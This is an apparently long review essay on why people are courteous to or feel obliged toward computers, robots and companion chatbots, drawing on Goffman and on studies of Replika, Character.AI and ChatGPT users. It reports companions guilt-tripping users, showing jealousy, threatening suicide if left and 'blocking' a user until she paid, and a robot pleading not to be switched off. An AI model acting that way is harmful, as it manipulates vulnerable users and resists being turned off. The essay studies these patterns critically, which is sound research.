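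The statistics in this short paper warrant some caution. It reports a t value of 14.60 for the number of comparisons; a t value compares a difference with the scatter in the data. With 38 people across the two groups, a t value that large would mean the groups differed by more than four standard deviations, which almost never happens in psychology. The figure is more likely a misprint or a different statistic with the wrong label.

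A later attempt to reproduce Fogg's work on reciprocity failed. In *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012) had students at the University of Utah work through a desert survival problem with a helpful or an unhelpful computer, which then asked them to rank colors by brightness. The computer's helpfulness did not significantly affect how many rankings the 54 students did for it. More agreeable students did fewer favors for the helpful computer, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But everyone did the second task on the machine they had used for the first, so the experiment did not make the comparison that had produced the original result. The researchers also excluded seven students who had done far more rankings than the rest.

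Gerritsen and colleagues add that Fogg's participants did not explicitly report feeling beholden to the computer. So even if the original result is sound, it is evidence that people returned a favor, not that they felt obliged to.

### Habit or face

In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon described politeness and reciprocity toward computers as overlearned behavior. People have practiced these courtesies so often that a few cues, such as words on a screen and a partner that takes turns, trigger them before anyone considers whether they are appropriate. Nass and Moon rejected the explanation that users anthropomorphize computers by believing that the machines have human characteristics.

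Reeves and Nass had already offered an evolutionary reason for this. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so treating it as one was a safe rule. They retell a story about a congressional hearing at which the puppeteer Shari Lewis had her puppet, Lamb Chop, make a statement about television violence. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop. Reeves and Nass say people can override such responses by thinking, but this takes effort, and they tend to fail when they are tired or busy.

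People might be polite to machines out of habit or to protect someone's face, and the two explanations predict different changes in their manners. Suppose a user believes that a student next door is writing the words on the screen, then learns that a program is. If politeness is a habit, the user's manners should stay much the same, because the words have not changed. If the user was protecting a face, the news should matter a good deal. A show of fear or hurt should also matter more on the face account. People who give in to it should be able to say afterwards that they felt sorry or did not want to be unkind, whereas people acting from habit would have no such reason to give.

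The participants' denials are weaker evidence for habit than they seem, because Goffman also thought people follow most rules of conduct without noticing. Self-respect could also lead a person to treat the student and the program alike, and an observer could easily mistake that for habit.

In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had 130 Stanford students discuss by text how to rank twelve items salvaged from a plane crash in the desert by how much each would help a survivor. Some students thought they were talking to a program, and others thought they were talking to a student in the next room. In fact, everyone received comments from the same script, so the experiment tested the effect of that belief alone.

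Students who believed they had a human partner wrote longer comments and spent more time on them. They also made far more remarks that had to do with the relationship, an average of 11.9 against 2.8. These included compliments, personal disclosures ("I'm a vegetarian") and questions about what the partner thought, along with some hostile remarks. Two coders who did not know what each student believed could guess it correctly from the transcript 79 percent of the time.

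This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people treat computers just as they treat people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found a similar difference in interviews. Participants deferred more to an interviewer labeled as human than to a computer, and tried harder to engage or appease it. Even so, the students who thought they were talking to a program made a few relationship remarks. People may show a minimum of courtesy out of habit, and add to it when they think they are talking to a person.

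A more recent study, which the University of Florida summarizes in *The Psychological Mechanisms Behind Users' Social Response to Emerging Technologies*, covered technologies from books to smart speakers. It found that mindless responding explained people's social reactions better than mindful responding did, but the two were highly correlated, which makes it difficult to separate their effects.

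For *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, Clark, Doyle and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 university staff and students. Most had used voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa, though many had done so very rarely. The interviewees valued trust and shared history in conversations with friends, but saw a voice assistant as a tool and questioned why anybody would need a bond with one. If Nass and Moon are right, they might still thank Siri without thinking about it.

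### Robots that object

None of the computers in these experiments complained about how people treated them, so robots that protest are a closer comparison for a companion app that begs its user to stay.

In 2012 the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues described an experiment with 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot named Robovie, until an experimenter interrupted the robot's turn in a game and put it in a closet over its objections. In interviews, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. They thought that it deserved fair treatment and that people should not harm it psychologically but could buy and sell it. The 15-year-olds were less inclined than the younger children to see it this way. Because an adult had shut the robot away, the children were judging someone else's conduct and had no reason to feel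 guilty about their own.

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, left the decision to the participants. They invited 85 people, nearly all of them students, to spend ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The participants planned a week of activities with it and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. For about half of them, the robot joked and talked about itself, and claimed that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself. For the others, it recorded their answers and moved on. (An experimenter in another room was choosing its lines from a script.)

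At the end, a voice on a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of each group, the robot then cried out, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not "brighten up again". Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with only one of the 42 who did not hear it. Whether the robot had earlier been chatty or businesslike made no significant difference.

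The 14 people who left the robot on gave their reasons, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for it, six didn't want to act against its will, three said they had simply had the choice, and two were afraid of doing something wrong. One man wrote that he would have felt guilty going against the robot's will, which looks like considerateness toward the robot. Another wrote that "as a good human" one does not want to put anything or anyone in a position to feel fear. His remark is at least partly about the kind of person he wants to be, which is closer to self-respect.

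Habit alone doesn't easily explain answers like these, unless the plea was just an unusually strong cue and people made up their reasons later. But the plea's effect also depended on people's attitudes. It delayed people who were comfortable with robots, and had no detectable effect on how quickly people with very negative attitudes reached for the button. If the words alone had triggered a habit, both groups would probably have hesitated.

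Most people who heard the robot's plea still switched it off, but they took an average of 10.0 seconds, compared with 4.7 for those who heard no plea. This delay is a poor measure of moral reluctance. People took longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when the robot had been businesslike before it pleaded, and only 6.2 seconds when it had been chatty. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that an emotional outburst from a machine that had shown no feelings confused people about what they were dealing with. People who were enthusiastic about technology also took longer, perhaps because they were curious about what the robot would do next.

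People liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked it more felt more stress after the switching-off episode. This bears on the prediction that obligation will grow with closeness and with displays of hurt. Some people acted differently when the robot displayed hurt, but ten minutes of friendly talk seems to have affected only people's feelings. Ten minutes is hardly enough to form a close relationship, and people can feel stress without feeling that they owe the robot anything.

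The setting probably mattered as well. The participants knew that cameras were recording them, and many took the experimenter's remark at least partly as a request. Horstmann and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and others repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. An experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks and urged them on if they wanted to stop. Although they showed compassion for the robot, all of them went to the maximum voltage, compared with 40 percent in Milgram's corresponding study, where the victim was an actor. Compassion for a machine may therefore give way easily when a person in charge says to carry on, whereas someone using a companion app alone has nobody telling them to leave.

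### Goffman as a specification for robots

Engineers have also used Goffman's ideas to work out how a machine should treat people. In *Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents*, Bassetti, Blanzieri and colleagues (2023) propose that designers build robots to handle what Goffman called the expressive order, the side of an encounter that concerns face, roles and relationships and runs alongside its practical business.

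Their example is a robot bartender. A program can represent the practical side of an order as a series of logical steps in which the customer requests a coffee and the robot accepts the request and asks for payment. Suppose the customer then knocks over the box of sugar and says, "I'm sorry. I'm clumsy today." A robot that handles only the practical side would then announce the price. The proposed robot would first say something like "There are days like that," which accepts the apology and plays down the mishap.

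Some of the more delicate rules deal with misunderstandings. Suppose the robot asks whether the customer wants white or brown sugar and the customer says "Yes, please." If the robot replied "Both of them?", it would make the mistake obvious. Bassetti and colleagues favor "Do you prefer brown sugar then?", because it lets the customer correct the error without having to admit to one. Their table of such troubles, which includes a customer who comes to the counter and orders nothing, lists why each event disrupts the encounter, whether anyone intended it, how acceptable it is, and how the robot could repair it.

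Bassetti and colleagues disagree with earlier designers who divided activities into rituals and technical tasks. People apologize and thank each other in the middle of practical work, so a robot has to handle the ritual and the task at once. The researchers wrote in 2023 that artificial agents could not yet do this. Chatbots built on language models now routinely produce replies that do both.

This design turns Goffman's account of what people do into instructions for a machine, which needs no feelings to follow them. The robot almost always protects the customer's face. Bassetti and colleagues mention in passing that a robot might also need to save its own "face" (their quotation marks), but they do not say what it would lose otherwise. A robot that always accepted apologies gracefully would give customers many cues to be courteous, but those cues alone would not give them a reason to feel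 that they owe it courtesy. A designer who followed Goffman fully would have to include avoidance rituals as well as friendly ones, so that the robot would let customers finish their coffee and leave.

### The politeness experiment thirty years later

Evelien Heyselaar, a communication researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, repeated the Stanford politeness experiment with 132 participants, using the original scripts. Seventy-four rated the computer on the machine that had taught them, and 58 rated it on an identical machine in the next room. Heyselaar left out the paper questionnaire because answers on paper might differ from answers on a screen for reasons other than politeness. Both groups gave the computer an average of 5.7. The ratings also varied by about the same amount in both groups, whereas in the original experiment they varied less among participants who answered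 on the same computer.

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The Stanford participants were experienced users by the standards of their time, but they mostly used computers to write documents and email. A machine that assessed its own performance would have been new to them. By 2022 an ordinary desktop computer was familiar. If Heyselaar is right, people will also stop treating chatbots and robots as social actors once they are used to them. The result counts directly against Reeves and Nass, who held that the response was automatic in everyone and that experience made no difference.

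Another possibility is that the original effect was smaller than it looked. With ten people in each group, only a very large difference could have stood out, and small experiments that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Nass and his colleagues got the result more than once, but all within the same research program. Heyselaar's sample was large enough to rule out anything close to the original difference, though it could have missed a small one.

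Another possible explanation, raised by Heyselaar, is that participants were polite on both computers because they now assume that all computers are connected and that whatever they type on one will reach the other. The averages fit this explanation, because ratings on the same computer hardly changed, from 5.6 to 5.7, while ratings on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. If people had stopped being polite, one would expect ratings on the same computer to have fallen toward the franker ratings that people gave elsewhere. But the averages come from students in different countries a generation apart, so the comparison proves little.

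Novelty is also not a very good explanation for the other studies that Heyselaar reviews. One of the successful studies, from 2018, tested whether people are polite to smartphones, which most of them had been carrying for years. A lost robot that asked people for help in 2016 counts as new technology, while robots in a 2021 study count as familiar, although few people can have got used to robots in those five years.

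Heyselaar's replication damages the habit account more than it damages Goffman's. Like the original, it used a computer that never said "I" and expressed no emotion. Such a machine makes hardly any claim to face, so Goffman's theory can easily explain why people were frank about it. A robot or companion app that pleads with its user makes a stronger claim, but the experiment did not test one.

Even so, the novelty explanation and Goffman's theory lead to conflicting predictions about companion apps. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it lower for intimacy and likability with each conversation. If users' sense of obligation follows the same course, it should be strongest in newcomers and fade with use, whereas Goffman's theory of face implies that it should grow as the relationship becomes closer.

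## Companion apps and users who feel needed, 2017 to 2026

A relationship that lasts for months might show whether a user's sense of obligation grows with closeness or fades as the novelty wears off, which a ten-minute laboratory session can't. Luka launched the companion app Replika in 2017. It had more than 10 million users by 2022, and some people have talked to the same companion for years. Most of the evidence about how they feel comes from Reddit posts, interviews, and chats that users agreed to share with researchers.

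### Replika users who looked after their chatbot

Luka advertised Replika to "anyone who wants a friend with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) found that some users still experienced a good deal of drama. They studied the app's Reddit forum, which had 36,800 members in late 2021, and searched it for words related to mental health, such as "therapist", "lonely" and "panic attack". After removing unrelated posts, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames, written between June 2017 and April 2021. They analyzed these using grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the material instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand.

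Laestadius and colleagues settled on the category of emotional dependence, an excessive attachment that a person keeps up even though it makes them unhappy. Psychologists use the term for couples. The researchers argue that it differs from ordinary dependence on a phone or a game because the dependent person also takes the partner's role, seeing their own wishes from the partner's point of view and putting the partner's needs first. Some Replika users did this, feeling that Replika had needs and emotions of its own that they had to attend to, and this often led them to use the app more.

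Three conditions seem to have worked together. Users wanted support, Replika gave them support that helped at least partly, and its messages created the impression of a sentient partner in a two-way relationship. The first two would be enough to bring someone back every evening, but only the impression of a two-way relationship gives that person a reason to feel needed. That impression is also the part that resembles Goffman's rule of considerateness.

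Bad or potentially harmful experiences appeared in 218 of the posts and good ones in 144, with some posts describing both. The ratio is a poor guide to Replika users in general, because the search terms picked out people writing about distress. Two earlier studies, using data from spring 2019, had found no worrying harms to mental health. Luka later made the app more immersive and began charging for some features that had been free, so the difference in findings may reflect changes in the product as well as the choice of posts.

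### What companions wrote and how users answered

A post about a needy chatbot is one person's account of what the chatbot wrote. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. They also asked for screenshots to get closer to the original words, and 13 participants shared excerpts from their chats. Six of the 16 had used a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, as their companion.

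One man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that his remark had made it wonder whether, once his life improved, he would "stop talking to me altogether". He asked why that concerned it. His question is just a natural response to someone mentioning a worry. It shows ritual conduct, but the excerpt doesn't show whether he felt he owed the companion any comfort.

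A 20-year-old woman who had been with her companion on the app Maoxiang for more than a year described mornings when she told him she loved him. He would ask repeatedly whether she meant it or was only there because he met some need of hers. She kept swearing that she loved him, but he always replied with disbelief. In Goffman's corrective interchange, the injured party's acceptance allows everyone to move on. Because this companion never accepted her reassurances, each one called for another.

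Chen and Hiniker report that participants found such pleas effective and felt obligated to care for their companions. In support, they quote the same woman at length as she imagines the relationship from the companion's side, a good example of role-taking. She says his sense of time depends almost entirely on her messages, so he may need company more than she does. But she also says his unprompted messages may be partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, and she never quite says that she owes him anything.

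Other users managed their companion's feelings for less clear reasons. A 21-year-old woman mentioned her boyfriend to her Character.AI companion, which asked why she had another man. She began calling him "my boy best friend", and the companion responded a little better. Goffman would recognize this as tact, since people often choose a milder word to spare someone. But she told the researchers she wasn't a big fan of the companion's jealousy, and she may just have wanted to avoid another jealous reply.

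The most extreme message in the study came from a Character.AI companion that had insulted its user and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she wanted to break up, it wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She recalled that this scared her a lot, because suicide is not a light subject even when the speaker isn't a real person, and that she was now afraid to try another relationship with an AI. She reported fear but did not mention a duty to stay. The character came from a book in which he has a mental illness, so the book, as well as the platform, may have contributed to the threat. A chatbot's plea is poor evidence of what its user feels, because it can produce guilt, fright, irritation or no reaction.

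Quarrels also cost one participant money. Her companion, on the app BIMOBIMO, would angrily "block" her during arguments, and the messages she sent to win him back used up her free daily allowance, so she had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker include such cases in what they call relationship-based deceptive patterns, designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and tend relationships. Because they studied users and chats rather than companies, they can show that a quarrel leads to a paywall, but not that anyone planned it.

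### Guilt toward the chatbot and guilt about using it

Explicit statements of guilt toward a chatbot are much rarer than displays of need by chatbots. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a study of posts probably written by teenagers, includes one such statement. The user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, but also said they knew the chatbot was not real. This is felt obligation in a strict sense, since the user thought of the chatbot as the injured party. It also counts against the prediction that the feeling will weaken in people who believe nobody can get hurt.

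Namvarpour and colleagues started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They filtered these by keyword, had the language model GPT-4o-mini judge whether each remaining writer was likely to be between 13 and 17, and ended up with 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. They connect the guilt over the schoolmate to chatbots that simulate distress, and cite a user whose character acts upset when told the user will be away for a while. The connection is plausible, but the two remarks may come from different people, and we don't know what the guilty user's chatbot had written.

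Much of the guilt in this material is about using a chatbot rather than letting it down. The researchers' largest theme, with 1,730 posts, covers guilt, stigma, neglected schoolwork and loss of control. One user in this group wrote that relying on the chatbot felt like turning against the person they wanted to be. This kind of guilt fits Goffman's rule of self-respect. Feeling that they are letting themselves down gives users a reason to leave, whereas guilt toward the chatbot gives them a reason to stay.

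Users also express guilt in the chats themselves. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 114 chats that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika. One woman treated a chatbot named Alaric as her romantic partner and had told it that it helped keep her alive. After it expressed support and admiration, she wrote that she felt really guilty for not making as much time for it as she should have.

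In the researchers' account, her guilt came just after the companion had been kind to her, not after a plea. It resembles the guilt of someone who keeps receiving presents and has sent none back, which is how Goffman explained why people feel obliged to return a greeting or a compliment. A companion may therefore be able to make a user feel indebted without begging, and a search for manipulative messages would miss this.

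The same woman thought that Alaric owed her something too. She complained that it no longer sent her messages, gifts, flowers and poems, and that it sometimes seemed not to care whether she came back. She appears to have held herself and the chatbot to one standard of attentiveness. Other users in the study held themselves to no such standard. One rejected a chatbot's attempt to start a friendship. Another stopped replying after a chatbot said that it had a theory to share. (Neither transcript tells us whether they felt rude.)

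Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, came closest to measuring guilt directly. They recruited 52 people with an emotional connection to a chatbot on Chinese social media and interviewed them. The article describes a "prominent" sense of guilt at neglecting the AI, but its appendix attributes this to only two of the 52. The researchers then drafted a questionnaire that included the statement "I feel guilty when I have not interacted with the AI for a while."

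That statement is not among the 20 in the final version, which the researchers based on answers from 673 Chinese users. They dropped statements that did not belong clearly to one cluster of answers or that fitted the theory poorly, so its absence doesn't mean that few people agreed with it. The final version keeps two statements about looking after the AI, including "When the AI becomes emotional, I will try to comfort it."

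Users who saw their AI as more than a tool averaged 4.19 out of 5 on the part of the questionnaire that contains these two statements. But the other three statements in that part are about confiding in the AI and sharing daily life with it, which could account for much of the score. And people might comfort a chatbot out of obligation, out of fondness, or to get the conversation back to normal.

### Why nobody knows how common the feeling is

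None of these studies can establish what share of companion users feel obliged to their chatbots, because each found participants in a way that favored people with something to report. Laestadius and colleagues searched for words about mental health. Namvarpour and colleagues gave posts extra points for combinations such as attachment with distress. Chen and Hiniker wrote to some people because those people had already posted about their relationships. Nguyen and colleagues depended on donors, and 167 of the 303 users in the original survey agreed to donate anything. A person who feels little or no obligation when closing the app has little reason to post about it. The studies could also miss people who do feel obliged, because those who are embarrassed about feeling guilty toward software may not mention it.

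Nguyen and colleagues found at least one sign of emotional overreliance in 63.2 percent of the conversations, but neither guilt nor obligation is among the 14 signs they looked for. The most widespread sign was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, as when a user asked one for a story about its life as a spy. They counted the guilt that the woman expressed to Alaric as distress, one of 35 kinds of harm that they looked for separately. They also left out conversations that consisted entirely of role-play, although a user may well feel something toward a character in a story. Both they and Namvarpour and colleagues paraphrase what people wrote to protect users' privacy, so we can't be sure that "guilty" was always the user's own word.

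The studies provide even less evidence about whether obligation grows or fades. In the donated chats with usable dates, the average recorded history covered 92 days, but the median was 0.1 days, or between two and three hours. Chen and colleagues questioned each person only once. If people with long relationships felt more obliged, the feeling might have grown, or those who never had it might have stopped using the app. To tell which, researchers would need to follow the same users from their first week.

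### Companions that ask for nothing

Many users are drawn to a companion chatbot because they owe it nothing. In one account that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, a user describes the chatbot as a therapist, friend, partner and listener that never asks for anything in return. Another user valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment, and without having to work around anyone else's schedule or moods. One teenager said that because the chatbot supplied most of what they wanted, real people now found it harder to meet their expectations.

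*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views among adults. The researchers surveyed 204 people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 15 users of each. A 43-year-old man said that Replika gave him all he needed "without the hassle that the human partner can bring", and that he could be himself, with no social masks or expectations. A 25-year-old liked being able to change the subject abruptly without Replika taking it personally, and wanted to keep the right to turn it off.

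These users describe a rest from face-work, which is hardly necessary with a partner that never takes offense. This is consistent with Goffman's theory, but it limits what the theory can predict about companion apps. Someone who chose Replika because it makes no demands is unlikely to feel obligated to it out of considerateness, however close they become, unless it starts making demands.

Other users are deeply attached to their chatbots but stop short of treating them fully as people, a pattern that Manoli and colleagues call bounded personhood. About half of the Replika users they interviewed thought its humanlike qualities were genuine, while the rest were torn. A 52-year-old man who called himself married to his Replika, and was expecting a virtual child with her, said he was not ready to care about her well-being as much as a human's. In the survey, only 27.2 percent of the Replika users,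 who were heavy users, believed that AI was already sentient.

A 50-year-old woman showed both attitudes in one quarrel with her Replika. She asked him whether, if he loved her unconditionally, he shouldn't advise her to delete the app. He replied that he wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. Heartbroken, she pleaded for forgiveness, as Goffman would expect of somebody who thinks she has hurt her partner. Then she erased the conversation from his memory, which removed the offense without her having to wait for him to accept her apology, as she would have had to with a person.

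In interviews with 15 Replika users, Manoli and colleagues found that some felt morally responsible for their companions whether or not they believed the chatbots' humanlike abilities were real. A 40-year-old woman asked what her "ethical obligations as a partner" were, given that she had a body and could do things in the world that Replika couldn't. One obligation she named was backing up its chat history regularly. The sample is too small to show whether users who doubt those abilities feel less obliged on average than those who believe in them.

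Laestadius and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users of the chatbot Mitsuku did not become friends with it, partly because it seemed predictable and had no shared history with them. They argue that Replika does better on these counts, so findings about one chatbot may not apply to another. Goffman's theory allows for obligation without attachment, as when a customer buys from a street salesman to avoid a scene.

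Studies disagree about whether companions are good for their users. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, cites evidence of reduced isolation and of emotional dependence and social withdrawal. This question is separate from whether users feel obligated, because a user could benefit from a companion and still feel guilty about neglecting it, or become dependent on one without feeling any duty toward it.

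### Staying because there is nobody else

That last possibility is the subject of power-dependence theory, which the sociologist Richard Emerson proposed in 1962. Emerson argued that one person's power over another comes from the other's dependence. He wrote this as

$$P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

where $P_{BA}$ is the power of B over A, and $D_{AB}$ is A's dependence on B. Dependence increases with how much A wants what B provides, and decreases with how easily A can get it elsewhere. If Maria needs to talk about her divorce at two in the morning and only one friend will pick up, that friend has considerable power over her, even without wanting it. If three friends would pick up, each has much less. The theory needs no face, no rule of considerateness and no guilt.

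Emerson wrote about people and groups, but his idea applies easily to companion apps. The company holds the power because it controls access, memory and price, and with millions of customers it hardly depends on any one of them. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user who kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. A woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues was sad to be telling her troubles to an AI because she felt she had no one else. Neither said that the chatbot needed them. A lack of alternatives would be enough to explain why they kept coming back, though an observer who saw only that they returned might attribute it to a sense of duty.

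The two theories differ on what happens when a user finds an alternative to the companion. According to Emerson, a new friend should make the user less dependent on the companion, since the user can now get some of the same comfort elsewhere. On Goffman's account, a new friend could make the user feel more obligated, because spending time with the friend may feel like deserting the companion. The teenager who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school fits Goffman's account better. So does the woman who renamed her boyfriend, although she may have been trying to avoid conflict.

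A result from the bonding questionnaire also counts against a simple version of power-dependence theory. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between single users and users with a partner, either in overall bonding or on the part of the questionnaire about fear of losing the AI. If people cling to chatbots because they lack alternatives, single users should score higher. Still, relationship status is a crude measure of alternatives, since a partner may be asleep when the user wants to talk, or may be the problem the user wants to talk about.

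Dependence and a sense of duty may act on the same person. Laestadius's Replika users became dependent because they came for support that they could not easily find elsewhere, and some then felt a duty to Replika because they came to believe it needed them. To separate the two, researchers could compare users who are equally short of company, some with a chatbot that expresses needs and some with one that never does. If lack of alternatives alone makes leaving hard, both groups should find it equally hard to leave.

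### Grief after updates and retirements

When a company alters or withdraws a companion, users' reactions show what they think has happened. A user who felt a duty to the chatbot might feel that they had failed to protect it, whereas one who only depended on it would feel that they had lost it.

In 2023, Replika removed its erotic role-play feature while facing a ban from Italy's data protection authority. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* quotes the researcher A. Rocha, who describes how chatbots that had been intimate with their users began responding to certain words with scripts that sounded corporate and sometimes legal. Users mourned this as a change of personality and called their chatbots "lobotomized", and forum moderators posted mental health resources.

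"Lobotomized" implies that somebody had injured the chatbot, and so wronged it as well as its user. But users also threatened to delete the app even though they still had feelings for their companions. That threat is hard to explain as care for an injured companion. It makes more sense as pressure on the company, which had something to lose if enough people left.

OpenAI met similar resistance in August 2025, when it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o from the standard menu. Some of the people who protested had become attached to GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying users. Emerson would have called this a coalition, because each user depended on OpenAI far more than OpenAI depended on them, but together they could make it reverse a decision. Although the campaign protected a model, we can't infer from that whose interests the campaigners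 had in mind.

Users wrote about such changes mostly in terms of their own loss. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected, one user compared an update to an unwanted breakup and another said that the character was now dead. A third wanted the familiar character back, with its recognizable wording, emojis and excited punctuation. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research by Banks in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate shut down. Grief alone doesn't show that users felt obligated to their chatbots, because people also grieve for those they loved but had no duty to.

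Researchers have also tended to ask about loss. Chen and colleagues asked their interviewees how they would feel if the AI's memory of them disappeared, and their questionnaire includes a statement about being heartbroken when the AI doesn't recognize the user after a system update. It has no statement about having let the AI down, so users who felt that way would have had to bring it up themselves.

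Users sometimes give self-interested reasons for behavior that looks protective. People in the teenagers study copied old conversations into new accounts, kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten, and in one case built a substitute platform because they couldn't stand waiting for access to return. The user who copied the conversations wanted to continue with the same characters for their own enjoyment. The 40-year-old woman who backs up her Replika's chats does almost the same thing, but says she does it for Replika. Hers is the clearer case of duty, and no update prompted it.

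Users can also protect a companion by blaming someone else for what it does. Another woman interviewed by Manoli and colleagues had nightmares for days after her Replika produced a passage of sexualized violence during role-play. She attributed "all the bad stuff" to the programming and the app around Replika, not to Replika itself. People excuse a friend in the same way when they say it was the drink talking. Her explanation let her keep a good opinion of the companion and put the blame on the company.

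## Apologies, thanks and flattery from general assistants, 2022 to 2026

Companies sell ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as help with work, study and errands. A person who asks one of them to shorten an email isn't looking for a friend, so any courtesy probably comes from something other than attachment. Users are still often courteous. In April 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put the cost of their politeness at tens of millions of dollars, according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. The assistants also apologize when users correct them, thank users for confiding in them and praise users' ideas.

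### Politeness in surveys and in chat logs

In June and July 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and 43 percent said they regularly used "please" or "thank you" with AI tools. According to Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'*, 55.5 percent in the United Arab Emirates said they did so always or often, compared with 32.3 percent in the United States and 31.1 percent in Denmark.

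Other polls of Americans have found far more courtesy. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 67 percent of users are polite. When Talker Research polled 2,000 American office workers who use AI, 86 percent said they used "please" and "thank you" with it, and 27 percent said they did so every time. Some of this spread must come from how the questions were worded, since a person who says "please" once a week could truthfully answer yes to one and no to another.

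Records of real conversations show much less politeness. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had a model label the user's tone in each conversation and gave the Stanford researchers only aggregated results. The model labeled 81.5 percent of the conversations blunt, meaning the user gave terse commands or bare requests without softening them or acknowledging the replies. It labeled 11.6 percent neutral, 5.6 percent polite, 0.9 percent rude and 0.4 percent deferential.

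These figures are hard to reconcile with the polls. If 27 percent of users were polite every time, and had as many conversations as everyone else, at least 27 percent of conversations would be polite. In the Claude records, 6.0 percent of conversations are polite or deferential. The polls and the records cover different people, and the heaviest users may be the least polite. But some poll respondents probably described how polite they would like to be.

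The Claude figure may also be too low. Each conversation got a single label, so one "please" in ten requests may not have counted. Before the study, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on only ten public conversations, and reworded the model's instructions until the labels matched on all ten.

In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) looked instead at individual messages, using 2,000 English prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, half from 2023 and half from 2025. In the 2025 sample, 10.9 percent of requests contained a politeness marker. A conversation usually contains several requests, so the share of conversations with at least one polite word should be higher, if the two sets of users are alike.

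The figure was 16.2 percent in the 2023 sample. Over the same two years, questions such as "Can you translate this song?" fell from 24.8 to 12.4 percent of indirect requests, while sentence fragments and pasted text with no instruction rose from 23.8 to 40.0 percent. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much an assistant can infer. That explains the shorter requests better than the missing "please", because the word never added anything to the instructions. ChatGPT also gained many users between the two samples, so the average could have fallen without anyone becoming less polite.

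Users thank chatbots mainly at the end of a conversation. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, counted courteous words in chats from 2023 between members of the public and a range of models. Users typically said "thank you" in their last message and seldom apologized, whereas the models apologized often. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) also describes thanks as a common way to close a successful exchange with ChatGPT, with examples such as "Thank you and have a great day!" The wish makes no literal sense for a program, so this user was evidently following the usual form of a farewell.

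Schneider and colleagues also found that users became more polite after the model's first reply. They conjecture that its fluent prose led people to treat it less like a machine. This fits the prediction that users will return the rituals a chatbot displays. But the rise in thanks has a simpler explanation, which is that people rarely thank anyone before they have received something.

### The reasons people give

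Most polite users explain their courtesy by describing themselves. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 68 percent of polite users said it was just their way. TechRadar reports that 82 percent of polite American users thought it was simply the nice thing to do, while 18 percent were being careful in case of an AI uprising. One office worker said, "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot". The worker is following Goffman's rule of self-respect by protecting an image of themselves as someone who isn't rude.

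Another office worker believed that an assistant is more likely to answer correctly if the request includes "please". Šekrst and Karlić cite a 2024 study that partly supports this, finding that impolite prompts could make a model's answers worse but very respectful ones did not reliably make them better. A user who says "please" for this reason is trying to get a better answer, as when wording a search query carefully, and the word is no longer a ritual in Goffman's sense.

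Goffman listed fear of a hostile reaction among the motives for protecting another person's face. A user who is polite out of caution, hoping that future machines will remember their manners, has that motive, even if half in jest. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that this caution persists in a stable minority and accounts for some of the politeness that remains. But researchers can't tell from a prompt's wording why someone typed it, and in the TechRadar figures niceness is more than four times as common a reason as caution.

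None of these reasons is that the user owes the assistant anything, which is consistent with the prediction that people can be courteous without feeling obliged. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the pollsters had offered obligation as an answer.

### Blunt requests and harsher judgments of people

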